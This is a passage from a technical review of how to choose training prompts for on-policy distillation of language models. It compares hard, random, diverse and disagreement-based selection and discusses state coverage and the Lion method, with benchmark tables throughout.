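Choosing hard problems mattered only when the set was very small, since 1,000 random problems also gave 53.6% in mathematics. Even then, the advantage was small, though consistent. In three repetitions with different problems, the average over all eight benchmarks was 48.7–49.1% with eight hard problems and 46.8–47.2% with eight random ones.

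GPQA's science questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, and the student began below that. It probably often failed to finish or give a usable answer, and part of its gain may come from finishing and giving usable answers more reliably.

Hard problems also worked better than random ones when the training data was code. Training on eight programming exercises labeled "hard" gave an average of 47.1% over the eight benchmarks, compared with 45.1% for eight random exercises and 47.3% for all 2,641.

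Four other pairs of models gave the same ranking in mathematics:

| Student | Teacher | Before | 8 random | 8 hard | All 17,000 | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 56.3% | 58.3% | 59.5% | 59.6% | 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Same model after reinforcement learning | 51.3% | 52.9% | 53.9% | 54.1% | 54.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B | 6.3% | 19.0% | 21.3% | 22.5% | 42.4% |
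| Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-4B | 12.7% | 27.0% | 29.2% | 30.8% | 42.4% |

The team used the same eight hard problems for every student-teacher pair but had measured their difficulty only for the first pair, so some may not have been hard for the larger models. In the two Qwen3 pairs, even training on the full collection left the student far below its teacher, so matching that result is a modest achievement.

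### Both models fail on the hard problems

On seven of the eight hard problems, neither model found the right answer in 16 attempts. On the eighth, the teacher succeeded once. Models can fail this way without disagreeing, since both may keep giving the same wrong answer. Hou and colleagues report success rates but not the answers, so it is unclear how many of the eight problems a disagreement filter would keep.

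The teacher and student differed most clearly on the eight problems in the medium group, where the teacher succeeded in 67% of its attempts and the student in 27%. Training on these problems produced a slightly worse student than training on the hard ones, even though a developer who wants problems that only the teacher can solve would pick the medium group.

Both models solved three of the eight problems in all 16 attempts, so these are zero-delta prompts. Training on any one of them alone still raised the student's mathematics score by 5.6 to 6.5 points, probably because the models differed in the tokens leading to their answers.

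One problem may count as hard only because its answer key is wrong. It concerns the probability that the integer nearest to x/y is even, where x and y are random numbers between 0 and 1. The probability is 5/4 − π/4, so the coefficients 5/4 and −1/4 add up to 1, but the key gives their sum as 4. OPD does not use the key, so the mistake doesn't harm training, but it shows that a success rate of zero can be only loosely related to what a problem teaches.

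### Responses of equal length

Hard problems draw longer responses, so Hou and colleagues tested whether length explains the advantage of hard problems. They cut off every response to an easy problem and a hard one at 1,024 tokens. More than 99.5% of the responses to each problem would have run past that limit, so the student trained on almost exactly the same amount of text in both cases. They repeated the test on a medium problem and a hard one with a limit of 2,048 tokens. The table shows the hard problem's lead in points, averaged over three competition benchmarks.

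| | Usual limit (7,168 tokens) | Equal length |
|---|---|---|
| Hard over easy | 3.9 | 0.5 |
| Hard over medium | 2.4 | −0.9 |

The advantage of hard problems disappeared when responses were the same length. This comparison used only two pairs of problems, but a related test gave a consistent result. When the team trained on one hard problem with limits of 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 7,168 tokens, accuracy rose with each increase. The student's word choice is also more random on hard problems, but this did not explain the advantage, since making the responses to an easy problem more random brought no gain.

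Cutting a response short changes its content as well as its length, however, because a model is likely to express doubt about its result and try another approach in the later part of a long response. "Alternatively" was among the tokens on which the student had moved closest to the teacher after training on one hard problem, but not after training on an easy one. The test therefore shows that the advantage comes from the later parts of the responses, but not whether it depends on the amount of text, its position, or its content.

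Training on more text is probably not enough by itself. In *Beyond Prompt Count*, a student trained on 48 grade-school problems averaged 44.0% on four sets of tests, while one trained on 48 harder problems averaged 51.0%. Extending the grade-school run until its total text roughly matched that of the other run raised its score only to 44.8%. The text's position in the response seems to matter more. Hou and colleagues found that students trained with response limits of 4,096 and 7,168 tokens matched the teacher about equally well over the first 4,000 tokens, but the student with the lower limit fell behind after that.

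The tests may also favour long training responses, because they allowed answers of up to 16,384 tokens and included many competition problems. A student that will mostly write short answers might gain nothing from hard prompts.

For prompts without an answer key, Hou and colleagues suggest selecting by response length instead of difficulty. They also warn against selecting for very long responses, in which the student's early mistakes add up and lead it into situations where the teacher's feedback is less reliable.

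### How much ground one problem covers

Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II*, offer an explanation of why a student can learn so much from so few problems. The teacher gives feedback on states, each made up of the prompt and the response so far. A single problem produces tens of thousands of states in each update, and these states change as the student does.

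Their measure, state coverage, compares the states from a small set of problems with those from the full collection:

1. Train a student on the full collection and record states at eight evenly spaced positions in a sample of its responses.
2. Represent each state by the teacher's last-layer activations at the state's final token.
3. Compress these activations to 50 dimensions and sort them into 200 clusters with k-means.
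4. Record states from the run under study in the same way and assign each to the nearest cluster.
5. Divide the number of clusters that received at least one state by 200.

A cluster counts as covered whether the run reached it once or a thousand times. State coverage therefore does not reflect the proportion of visits to each cluster, whereas the Jensen-Shannon divergence that Pandia and colleagues used does.

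Fu and colleagues used the same student and teacher as Hou and colleagues' main experiment. When they trained on one problem of medium difficulty, state coverage was 65.9% after 100 updates and 71.5% after 300. To build sets of several problems, they clustered the collection by text embedding and took one problem from each cluster. They also trained on 16 problems from a single cluster, to separate the effect of variety from that of the number of problems. Accuracy is the average over three mathematics benchmarks after 300 updates.

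| Training problems | State coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 59.1% |
| 1 | 71.5% | 66.9% |
| 16 from one cluster | 76.8% | 69.9% |
| 16 from 16 clusters | 98.9% | 70.9% |
| Full collection | 100% | 70.8% |

Sixteen varied problems matched the full collection in both columns. The narrow set of 16 did only about as well as four problems from different clusters, so variety seems to help when the number of problems is fixed.

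The table gives less support for state coverage as the explanation. Going from one problem to 16 similar ones added 5 points of coverage and 3 points of accuracy. Going from 16 similar problems to 16 varied ones added 22 points of coverage but only 1 point of accuracy. If coverage were the main cause, the second change should have raised accuracy more than the first. The 1-point difference could also be chance, since accuracy in a related pair of runs varied within a range of about 3 points after update 300.

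### How far to trust state coverage

The full-data run defines the clusters, so a small set gets no credit for reaching kinds of state that the full-data run never reached. The measure can also overstate a small set's coverage, because it assigns every state to the nearest cluster, however far away. Fu and colleagues found that 17.2% of the states from the one-problem run were unusually far from the reference states, compared with 3.8% for the 16 varied problems. Coverage also depends on the number of clusters. One problem covers 75.5% with 50 clusters and 56.4% with 500, although the ranking of the sets stays the same.

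A developer has to train on the full collection before computing state coverage, and by then has little reason to look for a smaller set. Fu and colleagues leave estimating state coverage from the prompts alone to future work.

A second measure does not need the reference run and leads to a similar conclusion. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Free On-Policy Distillation*, described each state by the student's activations and the correction implied by the teacher's feedback. Before any training, they calculated how much of the corrections on 2,048 other problems one could reconstruct by combining the corrections in the sample. They called this signal coverage, and it runs from 0 to 1. One response to one problem gave 0.11, and 4,096 responses to the same problem gave 0.51. Spreading the 4,096 responses over eight problems raised coverage to about 0.65, and spreading them over 1,024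 problems raised it only to about 0.73.

Different problems may also lead to similar states. Lin, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation*, recorded 61,440 states while training a student with 4 billion parameters on 7,680 problems. Of these states, 29.5% had a near match from a different problem, meaning that the teacher's activations for the two states had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. Some of these matches may just be stock phrases that open and close responses, but a large collection of problems evidently contains more repetition than its size suggests.

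### Does difficulty matter after all?

Fu and colleagues also trained the student on one problem at a time, using three problems that it had solved in eight, four and none of eight attempts. The gains were comparable, even though the student never solved the hardest problem during training. Shortening the responses also preserved the gain. Both results seem to contradict Hou and colleagues.

The two papers contradict each other less than they appear to. In Hou and colleagues' 24 runs, training on any single problem raised accuracy by at least 5.6 points, and hard problems raised it by an average of 2.0 points more than easy ones. Problems at the same level of difficulty differed from each other by up to 1.5 points, so Fu and colleagues, who tested only one problem per level, could easily have missed a 2-point advantage. Both sets of results show that a problem need not be hard to be useful.

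The results for eight random problems are harder to reconcile. Li and colleagues used the same student, teacher and collection as Hou and colleagues, but their eight random problems scored 56.3%, compared with 56.4% for the full collection. This leaves almost no gap for hard problems to close. The problems they drew may have been better ones. They also report each run's highest score at any checkpoint, which can hide small differences between runs. With a second pair, a Qwen3-1.7B student and a 30-billion-parameter teacher, eight random problems scored 47.7% and the full collection 47.4%.

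Li and colleagues then compared 1,000 problems from each of three collections. The student's initial success rate was 46% on one and 69% on another, and its initial token-level disagreement with the teacher differed almost threefold. The students' final scores were within 1 point of each other for the first pair of models and within 2 points for the second. These collections contrast less than Hou and colleagues' groups because each mixes easy and hard problems, but the results show no sign that more disagreement produces a better student. Wang and colleagues likewise found no average advantage for hard problems over random ones with the first pair.

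The experiments suggest that hard problems help a little when a developer can use only a handful of problems and the tests require long reasoning. The advantage probably disappears with a few hundred problems or more.

### Prompts with no problem in them

If the states matter more than the problem, a prompt might not need to contain a problem. Fu and colleagues tested this with three kinds of input. The first was an empty user message followed by the marker that opens the model's reasoning. The second added a one-line instruction about the type of task. The third was a set of 192,824 real chatbot requests, mostly general conversation and creative writing, with about 0.2% concerning mathematics. All three improved mathematics performance nearly as much as real problems did, though the gain from the chatbot requests was about a point smaller.

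Li and colleagues found out why this works and when it fails. They gave three students an empty prompt and counted how often each one made up a question and tried to answer it:

| Student | Responses with a self-made question | Share of the full-data gain from empty prompts |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 62.0% | 95.6% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 11.8% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.1% | 7.4% |

The first student, the one Fu and colleagues used, generated a varied set of problems from an empty prompt. Qwen3-1.7B tended to respond with a request for a question instead, which gives the teacher little reasoning to correct. So the prompt has to elicit reasoning, even if the topic hardly matters. Li and colleagues also trained the students on programming problems, after removing any that involved mathematics, and the students kept 96% and 92% of the gain in mathematics.

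### Why a narrow set does less harm in OPD

In most SFT experiments, each prompt comes with one fixed response, so removing a prompt removes everything the student would have learned from it, and a narrow set of prompts covers a narrow set of states. In OPD, the student writes new responses at every update, so a few prompts can still lead to many different states. This would explain why eight hard problems work here, even though image classifiers and language models did badly when trained on small sets of difficult examples with fixed labels or answers.

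Fu and colleagues tested the idea by replacing fresh responses with a fixed set of up to 64 responses to one problem, collected before training. The teacher still scored every token. Accuracy rose with the number of different responses in the set, but even with all 64, it stopped improving after about 200 updates.

Fixed responses can also supply variety if there are enough of them per prompt. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) used SFT on reasoning written by a 4-billion-parameter teacher, keeping only the correct responses. Drawing 128 responses to each of 500 problems worked about as well as drawing four to each of 16,000. Having many responses per prompt instead of one therefore matters more than the choice between SFT and OPD. But 500 problems is far more than eight, and the teacher's responses do not contain the student's own mistakes.

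A disagreement filter that makes the prompts less varied may therefore do less harm in OPD than in SFT with one response per prompt. The evidence comes from students with at most 8 billion parameters, and mostly from mathematics. In several teacher-student pairs, the teacher was the student after more reinforcement learning. Such a student may mainly need to change how it reasons, which it can practise on almost any problem. But a student that lacks particular facts or skills, such as reading percentiles off a chart, could not learn them from eight problems that don't require them.

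Results with several subjects fit this caution. Li and colleagues trained one student with separate teachers for mathematics, code and instruction following, which also wrote the questions. The student closed 76% of its initial gap to the teachers with eight questions in total, 85% with 64 and 98% with 1,000. Fu and colleagues needed fewer in a similar test, where training on 16 varied prompts per subject matched training on the full data.

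The short runs may also make small sets look better than they would in longer training. In Fu and colleagues' longest comparison, the model trained on one problem scored 1.3 points below the model trained on the full collection after 300 updates and 3.7 points below it after 1,000. Hou and colleagues continued three one-problem runs for 2,000 updates, and accuracy stayed level after about the first 300, but they report no equally long run on the full collection. Neither team reports a long comparison for eight or 16 problems.

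Training on a single prompt can lower a student's score. In *Beyond Prompt Count*, a student that scored 53.3% on programming tests before training scored between 50.0% and 61.4% after training on one programming problem, depending on the problem.

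## Disagreement tested against random choice

A developer who plans to train on only a few prompts could take the ones with the most disagreement from the pool or draw them at random. Wang, Lyu and colleagues compared these two methods and six others in *Beyond Prompt Count*. Random choice did slightly better than disagreement with both 8 and 48 prompts, and required no computation. Disagreement has done better in other experiments, which used other models, other measures of disagreement or a larger share of the pool.

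### Eight ways to choose

The main comparison used OPD with the same student and teacher as Hou and colleagues' main experiment, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and JustRL-DeepSeek-1.5B. The prompts came from the harder levels of DeepMath, a collection of mathematics problems. The team chose 8 prompts from 384 candidates and 48 from 2,304, about 2% of the candidates each time. It tried eight methods:

- Uniform random: give every candidate the same chance.
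- Stratified random: group the candidates by prompt length and by the student's success rate, then draw from each group in proportion to its size.
- Semantic diversity: start with the prompt nearest the centre of all the embeddings, then keep adding the prompt that is farthest from its nearest selected neighbour.
- Hard: take the prompts on which the student succeeds least often in eight attempts.
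- Shortest and longest (two methods): take the prompts to which the student writes the shortest or longest responses.
- Disagreement: take the prompts with the highest average token-level disagreement.
- Cost-D-opt: favour prompts whose gradients point in different directions, relative to the length of the responses.

The disagreement score is the clipped estimate of reverse KL described earlier. It averages over the tokens of each response, so it measures disagreement per token rather than total disagreement. Suppose one prompt has a 400-token response in which the two models' log probabilities differ by 2 on 20 tokens, and another has a 4,000-token response in which they differ by 2 on 100 tokens, with no difference on the remaining tokens. The scores are 0.10 and 0.05, so the first prompt ranks higher even though the second has five times as many tokens to correct.

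The table shows average accuracy over four sets of tests: competition mathematics, science questions and two kinds of programming problem. The ± values are standard deviations over three random draws. The other methods each have one set of prompts.

| Method | 8 prompts | GPU hours to choose | 48 prompts | GPU hours to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 37.65 ± 0.38 | 0 | 37.63 ± 0.21 | 0 |
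| Stratified random | 37.06 ± 0.25 | 1.1 | 37.02 ± 0.19 | 6.6 |
| Semantic diversity | 37.48 | under 0.1 | 36.74 | under 0.1 |
| Hard | 37.20 | 1.1 | 36.88 | 6.6 |
| Shortest | 36.49 | 2.2 | 37.19 | 15.2 |
| Longest | 37.39 | 2.2 | 37.49 | 15.2 |
| Disagreement | 36.94 | 3.3 | 36.95 | 16.3 |
| Cost-D-opt | 37.13 | 7.5 | 37.31 | 47.7 |

The student averaged about 30.7% before training, against the teacher's 39.8%, and every method closed between 64% and 77% of that gap. With 8 prompts, choosing by disagreement scored 0.71 points below uniform random choice, and nearly all of the shortfall was in mathematics (28.5% against 31.1%). With 48 prompts, it scored 0.68 points below, and the shortfall was in science and mathematics.

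Scoring a candidate for disagreement took 25 to 31 seconds of GPU time. At that rate, scoring all 57,000 problems in the filtered DeepMath collection would take at least 400 GPU hours.

### How much a gap of 0.7 points means

Three random draws give only a rough estimate of how much scores vary by chance. If the disagreement set were a fourth random draw, a gap at least this large would occur about 25% of the time with 8 prompts and 11% of the time with 48.

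Stratified random choice scored 0.6 points below uniform random choice at both sizes, nearly as far behind as disagreement, even though it keeps the pool's proportions of short, long, easy and hard prompts and so should perform about as well. For a separate experiment, the team trained on another random set of eight DeepMath problems. That set averaged 37.2%, with 29.2% in mathematics, which is closer to the disagreement set than to the average random draw. The results therefore give no sign that disagreement helped with this pair, and only weak evidence that it did harm.

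Choosing for diversity did not beat random choice either, and with 48 prompts it had the lowest average of all. However, unlike balanced sampling, always adding the farthest prompt tends to pick unusual prompts from the edges of the pool.

The result for hard prompts seems to conflict with that of Hou and colleagues, who found a small advantage for hard problems with the same two models. The pools may explain this, since Hou and colleagues drew from a collection with many easy problems, while a hard selection from DeepMath's harder levels can differ less from a random one. Hou and colleagues also counted a problem as hard only if both models nearly always failed, whereas Wang, Lyu and colleagues judged difficulty by the student alone.

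Random choice may do well because even a small random set changes the student in much the same way as the whole pool would. The team drew 2,000 random sets of eight prompts and compared each set's average gradient with that of all 384 candidates. The mean cosine similarity was 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. However, sets that matched the pool's gradient more closely did not reliably produce better students, so this is at most part of the explanation.

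### Code prompts and a larger teacher

The team repeated parts of the comparison with two other student-teacher pairs, choosing 48 prompts from 2,304 each time. In the first pair, the student was Qwen3-4B, the teacher was the same model after reinforcement learning on code, and the prompts were programming problems. In the second, the student was again Qwen3-4B, the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the prompts were DeepMath problems. The first column averages three programming tests, and the second averages the four sets of tests used before. A dash marks a method the team did not try.

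| Method | Code teacher | 30-billion teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 62.36 ± 0.22 | 50.58 ± 0.61 |
| Stratified random | – | 51.52 ± 0.83 |
| Semantic diversity | 62.67 | 51.05 |
| Hard | 62.58 | 51.04 |
| Shortest | – | 46.35 |
| Disagreement | 62.12 | – |
| Cost-D-opt | 62.41 | – |

Uniform random choice no longer led. Semantic diversity and hard selection did slightly better than it with both pairs, and stratified random choice did best with the large teacher. Disagreement came last on code, but only 0.55 points separated the best method from the worst. No method led in all the comparisons, as one would expect if most of the differences were due to chance.

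The shortest responses with the large teacher are an exception. Choosing them lowered the score by 4.2 points compared with random choice, far more than the spread between random draws. This fits Hou and colleagues' finding that the later parts of long responses matter.

### Dropping the lowest or keeping only the highest

In the chart experiment in *DeltaPrompts*, prompts with some disagreement kept improving the student as the set grew, while gains from random prompts levelled off. Wang, Lyu and colleagues' result need not contradict this, because they tested a different rule. They used the top 2% of a ranking, which are the most extreme prompts, whereas the chart filter dropped only zero-delta prompts and kept nearly a third of its pool.

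The scores also differ in that only token-level disagreement reflects wording. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) reports that teacher and student disagree more on style-related tokens than on mathematical ones. A token-level ranking may therefore favor prompts where the teacher writes differently from the student over prompts where it reasons better.

The pool, the size of the sets and their diversity matter too. A pool of hard mathematics problems probably contains few prompts on which the models match completely, so a random draw would include plenty of disagreement. Sets of 8 or 48 prompts are also far smaller than those in the chart experiment. That experiment matched its sets for diversity, whereas the top of a disagreement ranking may contain many similar problems.

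*Ask to Distill* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a less extreme selection. It ranked existing questions by token-level KL, kept the top 20%, and compared the result with OPD on the whole collection. The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics and code benchmarks, and over three sets of simulated customer-service tasks.

| Task | Student | Teacher | All questions | Top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
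| Mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning | 43.0 | 44.1 |
| Mathematics | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | JustRL-DeepSeek-1.5B | 50.5 | 48.6 |
| Mathematics | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 62.9 | 62.3 |
| Code | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.5 | 35.0 |
| Code | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 30.2 | 32.2 |
| Code | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 20.2 | 20.5 |
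| Customer service | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 40.4 | 40.9 |

The filtered questions did better in five of the seven cases, mostly by a point or less. The largest loss came in the pair with the JustRL teacher, where disagreement trailed random choice in *Beyond Prompt Count*. Disagreement may be a poor guide for that pair. Sun and colleagues did not train on a random 20% of the questions, so the gains could come from using a smaller set rather than from the ranking.

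In a second experiment, they divided mathematics questions into five groups by a score that closely follows disagreement (rank correlation 0.90). They trained the Qwen3-1.7B student on each group with the same number of tokens and three random seeds. Accuracy was 41.1% with the lowest group, 43.5% with the fourth and 43.1% with the highest. For this pair, avoiding questions with little disagreement helped, but moving from the fourth group to the highest didn't help further. This is consistent with both the chart result and the weak performance of the top 2%.

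Sun and colleagues also gave the student a single update on each of 1,500 questions and measured how much closer it came to the teacher on a fixed set of other questions. The rank correlation between a question's disagreement and this improvement was 0.73. It fell to 0.39 after they accounted for response length, the student's success rate and the entropy of its predictions. Much of the apparent value of disagreement therefore overlaps with these simpler properties.

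### Disagreement that the student cannot learn from

The highest disagreement might be less useful than a moderate amount because, in the common form of OPD, the teacher scores only the tokens that the student generates. If the teacher gives a high probability to a token that the student gives only 0.1%, the student will generate that token about once in a thousand visits to that position. Feedback can penalise the student's usual choices, but it will rarely reward that token.

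In *Not All Disagreement Is Learnable*, Wang, Lu and colleagues turn this idea into a score for each position in a response:

1. List the student's 16 most likely next tokens and the teacher's 16 most likely.
2. Compute the forward KL between the two models over the combined list. Call this the disagreement, D.
3. Add up the probability that the teacher gives to the student's 16 tokens. Call this the compatibility, C.
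4. Rescale D and C to run from 0 to 1 within each batch, capping extreme values.
5. Compute the learnable disagreement, D · C, and the incompatible disagreement, D · (1 − C).

Two positions can both have a D of 1 after rescaling. At the first, the teacher mostly prefers the student's second choice to its first, and C is 0.9. At the second, the teacher prefers a token outside the student's list, and C is 0.2. The learnable disagreement is 0.9 at the first position and 0.2 at the second, though ranking by D alone would place them equally.

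To test the score, the team saved a set of partial responses and measured how much closer the student came to the teacher on those same texts after training. In a regression, learnable disagreement had about twice the weight of incompatible disagreement (0.086 against 0.044). The team then trained on only about 3% of positions, chosen in different ways. KL fell by 0.047 with learnable disagreement, 0.033 with raw disagreement, 0.025 with incompatible disagreement and 0.021 with random positions. Raw disagreement beat random choice here but was less effective than learnable disagreement.

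Students trained on the 10% of positions with the most learnable disagreement did at least as well on benchmarks as students trained on all positions. With Qwen3-4B as teacher and Qwen3-1.7B as student, they averaged 44.9% against 42.4%. With Qwen3-14B as teacher and Qwen3-4B as student, both averaged about 54.6%. The comparison did not include students trained on positions chosen by raw disagreement alone or at random, and each average comes from repeated tests of a single trained student.

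Zhu and Wang (2026) compared disagreement with random choice in *Streaming On-Policy Distillation*. They trained a Qwen3 student of 0.6 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics and kept half of the positions in each batch. Accuracy was 69.5% when they kept the positions with the most disagreement, 71.8% when they kept random ones, and 72.6% when they ranked positions by disagreement multiplied by the number of likely tokens that the student and teacher shared. Each figure is the best of three checkpoints from one run, so the combined score's lead over random choice could easily be chance.

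All these results concern positions within a response. A prompt-level ranking averages over thousands of positions, so it could mix learnable and incompatible disagreement in any proportion. Sun and colleagues scored their five groups by multiplying disagreement by compatibility at each position before averaging, but the highest-scoring group was still not the best.

### Matching prompts to the teacher

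Which prompts work best also depends on the teacher. Wang, Lyu and colleagues trained two teachers from the same Qwen3-4B model, one by reinforcement learning on mathematics and the other on code. They then distilled each teacher back into the original model, using either 48 mathematics prompts or 48 programming prompts. The student scored 15.5% on competition mathematics before training. These are its scores afterwards:

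| Teacher | 48 mathematics prompts | 48 programming prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on mathematics | 46.5% | 30.9% |
| Trained on code | 24.8% | 34.1% |

With the code teacher, programming prompts improved the student's mathematics more than mathematics prompts did. The same reversal appeared on science questions and both programming tests, and it held in all five combinations of random seeds the team tried. The two teachers differed in other details of their training, so the subject may not be the only cause.

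A difficulty or diversity score that ignores the teacher would rank these prompts the same way in both cases, and would be wrong in one of them. Disagreement at least changes with the teacher. But the team drew the candidates in each selector comparison from a single source, so it did not test whether disagreement would pick the right source from a mixed pool, where it might be more useful.

One way to match prompts to a teacher is to take them from the teacher's earlier training. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, tried this with both the wording and the content of prompts. They first kept the same mathematics problems but replaced the surrounding instructions with those used to train the JustRL teacher, and accuracy rose on all three benchmarks. With another pair of models, problems from the teacher's own reinforcement learning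 gave better results than an equally large set from DeepMath.

Those problems also made the student's predictions much less varied during training. A student that nearly always writes the same thing is less likely to discover better responses, so Li, Zuo and colleagues suggest mixing in prompts that the teacher did not train on.

The benefit may come from using suitable kinds of problems rather than the exact ones the teacher trained on. In a more closely matched comparison, Wang, Lyu and colleagues used two sets of programming problems from the same mixture of sources, with the same template and similar lengths. The student scored 45.26% when distilled on problems the teacher had trained on and 45.28% when distilled on problems the teacher had not trained on.

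### Removing a weak source

Wang, Lyu and colleagues tested whether removing a source that works badly with a given teacher improves random selection. They used the 30-billion-parameter teacher and a pool with equal numbers of problems from DeepMath, DAPO-Math-17K and GSM8K. GSM8K's grade-school problems had worked badly on their own with this teacher. The team drew 48 prompts from the full pool, then drew 48 again after removing GSM8K, and repeated this for three random orders.

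Average accuracy in mathematics was 40.7% with GSM8K and 40.5% without it. Removing GSM8K lowered the score in two of the draws, by 1.8 and 0.9 points, and raised it by 1.9 in the third. The average on science and programming tests was also almost unchanged, at 54.7% with GSM8K and 54.5% without.

A further experiment suggests why. A student trained on 48 GSM8K problems scored 33.9% in mathematics. Replacing four of them with DeepMath problems raised the score to 40.0%, and training on those four DeepMath problems alone also gave 40.0%. A few suitable prompts were enough, and the 44 weak ones did not change the gain in mathematics. On the other tests, the four problems alone gave somewhat better results than the mixture. Weak prompts can also lower accuracy, as adding zero-delta prompts did in the chart experiments.

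## Lion: adding easy prompts to the hard ones

The selection methods in *Beyond Prompt Count* scored the candidates once, before training. Those scores go out of date as the student masters some prompts, and it may get worse at others. Lion, a 2023 method by Jiang and colleagues, adapts an older technique from image classification. After each round of training, it measures the gap between student and teacher again, and the teacher then writes new prompts, half of them based on prompts the student already answers well.

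### Generating images on which the models differ

Micaelli and Storkey (2019), in *Zero-shot Knowledge Transfer via Adversarial Belief Matching*, had a trained teacher network but none of its training images. They therefore trained a third network, the generator, to turn random noise into images on which student and teacher disagree. They repeated two steps:

1. Update the generator once, to increase the forward KL between the two models' class probabilities on its images.
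2. Update the student ten times on those images, to reduce the same KL.

Ten student updates remove much of the student's disagreement with the teacher on the current images, so the next generator update pushes the generator towards different ones. This makes it less likely to keep producing near-copies of one image that confuses the student. When Micaelli and Storkey added an explicit penalty for similar images, the student's accuracy fell. They believe that the images were already varied enough and that the penalty upset the balance between the generator and the student.

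In *Data-Free Adversarial Distillation*, Fang, Song and colleagues (2019) give the same explanation for why near-copies stop helping. Their student reached 93.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when trained without real images and 93.9% when trained on the original ones. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, it reached 67.7% without real images and 73.3% with them.

This mechanism was not enough for text. In *Towards Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation for Natural Language Processing* (2020), the generator produced only repeated, common tokens until the researchers pretrained it and added another loss. These changes raised the student's accuracy on a test of logical inference from 56.3% to 65.1%. Some later work on images doesn't rely on the mechanism alone either. *Relation-Guided Adversarial Learning for Data-free Knowledge Transfer* (2024), for example, explicitly trains the generator to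 produce variety within each class.

### Choosing examples the student is unsure about

Li, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Knowledge Distillation for Pre-trained Language Models*, selected from existing text instead. For each batch, they computed the entropy of the student's predictions and ran the teacher only on the examples with the highest entropy. With two classes, a prediction of 50% and 50% has an entropy of 0.69, and one of 90% and 10% has 0.33. The selection changes as the student learns.

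On SST-5, a set of film reviews with five grades, training on about 20% of the data matched training on all of it. But the team had first expanded 8,800 reviews to 176,000 by replacing words, so 20% was still four times the original number. On the original data, keeping a random half of each batch worked about as well as keeping the most uncertain half (46.8% against 46.7% on SST-5). Choosing the most uncertain examples had a clearer advantage when the team kept only 10% of the expanded data, with an average accuracy over several tasks of 77.7%, compared with 76.5% for random choice and 78.0% for all the data.

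Uncertainty is closer to difficulty than to disagreement. The teacher was also unusually uncertain about the selected examples, so many of them were probably hard for both models.

### How Lion works

The image generators learn from gradients that pass through the teacher, which a developer cannot obtain from a commercial model. Jiang and colleagues replaced the generator with written instructions to ChatGPT, which acts as teacher, judge and author of new prompts. The students were LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The starting prompts were the 52,000 from Alpaca, which go into both a training pool and a second collection, the cache. Each round has four steps:

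1. ChatGPT answers every prompt in the training pool, and the student learns from the answers by SFT.
2. Both models answer every prompt in the cache, and ChatGPT scores the answers. A prompt is hard if the teacher leads by at least 1.0 and easy otherwise.
3. ChatGPT writes 3,000 new prompts based on randomly chosen hard ones and 3,000 based on easy ones.
4. The new prompts replace the training pool and join the cache.

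Three rounds add 18,000 prompts, for a total of 70,000. Lion doesn't check whether a new prompt produces a gap before the student trains on it, so a new prompt counts as "hard" only because it resembles a hard prompt.

A novelty check discards any new prompt whose ROUGE-L overlap with a prompt in the cache is 0.7 or more. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, relative to their length. "Write a poem about the sea in winter" and "Write a poem about the moon in winter" share seven of eight words and score 0.875, so the check would reject the second. "Compose verses on a cold ocean" would pass, although it asks for nearly the same thing as the first. The check removes prompts with similar wording but cannot ensure that the remaining prompts call for different skills.

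The 13-billion-parameter Lion did better than Vicuna-13B, a model trained on about 70,000 user conversations with ChatGPT. On 80 open-ended prompts rated by GPT-4, Lion scored 98.4% of ChatGPT's total and Vicuna scored 92.6%. Lion scored 34.2% on AGIEval (questions from standardised exams) and 36.2% on BBH, while Vicuna scored 29.3% and 23.3%. The two models were trained on different prompts and responses, so this comparison does not show how much the selection of hard and easy prompts contributed.

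### Why half the new prompts come from easy ones

Jiang and colleagues say they include easy prompts to make the new prompts more diverse and to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier skills while it learns new ones. The hard prompts in the first round concentrated on complex tasks such as mathematics and code. Because the new prompts replace the training pool, a student given only hard ones would no longer be trained on most other tasks after the first round. Forgetting would be less of a risk for a developer who trains once on a single mixed set.

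Forgetting also exposes a weakness in the argument for hard prompts that Lion takes from Fang and colleagues. They point out that the average gap on hard prompts is larger than the average gap on all prompts. It is therefore an upper limit on the overall gap, and reducing it should reduce the overall gap too. But this holds only while those prompts remain harder than the rest. Suppose that 20% of prompts have a gap of 0.5 and the rest have a gap of 0.05, for an average of 0.14. If training on the hard prompts cuts their gap to 0.1 but lets the gap on the others rise to 0.2, the average increases to 0.18.

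Lion has some protection against this even without easy prompts. It rescores the whole cache in each round, so a prompt that the student has forgotten how to answer is then classified as hard and can serve as an example for generating new ones. But Lion runs only three rounds, so it has few chances to correct forgetting this way.

### Varying the mixture and the threshold

Jiang and colleagues trained the smaller Lion with five ratios of hard to easy new prompts. Open-ended scores are percentages of ChatGPT's rating. The last row gives the score expected from guessing, calculated from the number of options in each task.

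| Hard : easy | Open-ended | AGIEval | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 0 | 89.6 | 24.3 | 30.8 |
| 2 : 1 | 93.0 | 25.7 | 33.1 |
| 1 : 1 | 93.8 | 26.3 | 32.0 |
| 1 : 2 | 91.8 | 23.9 | 29.6 |
| 0 : 1 | 90.0 | 22.1 | 24.3 |
| (Guessing) | – | 22.5 | 29.7 |

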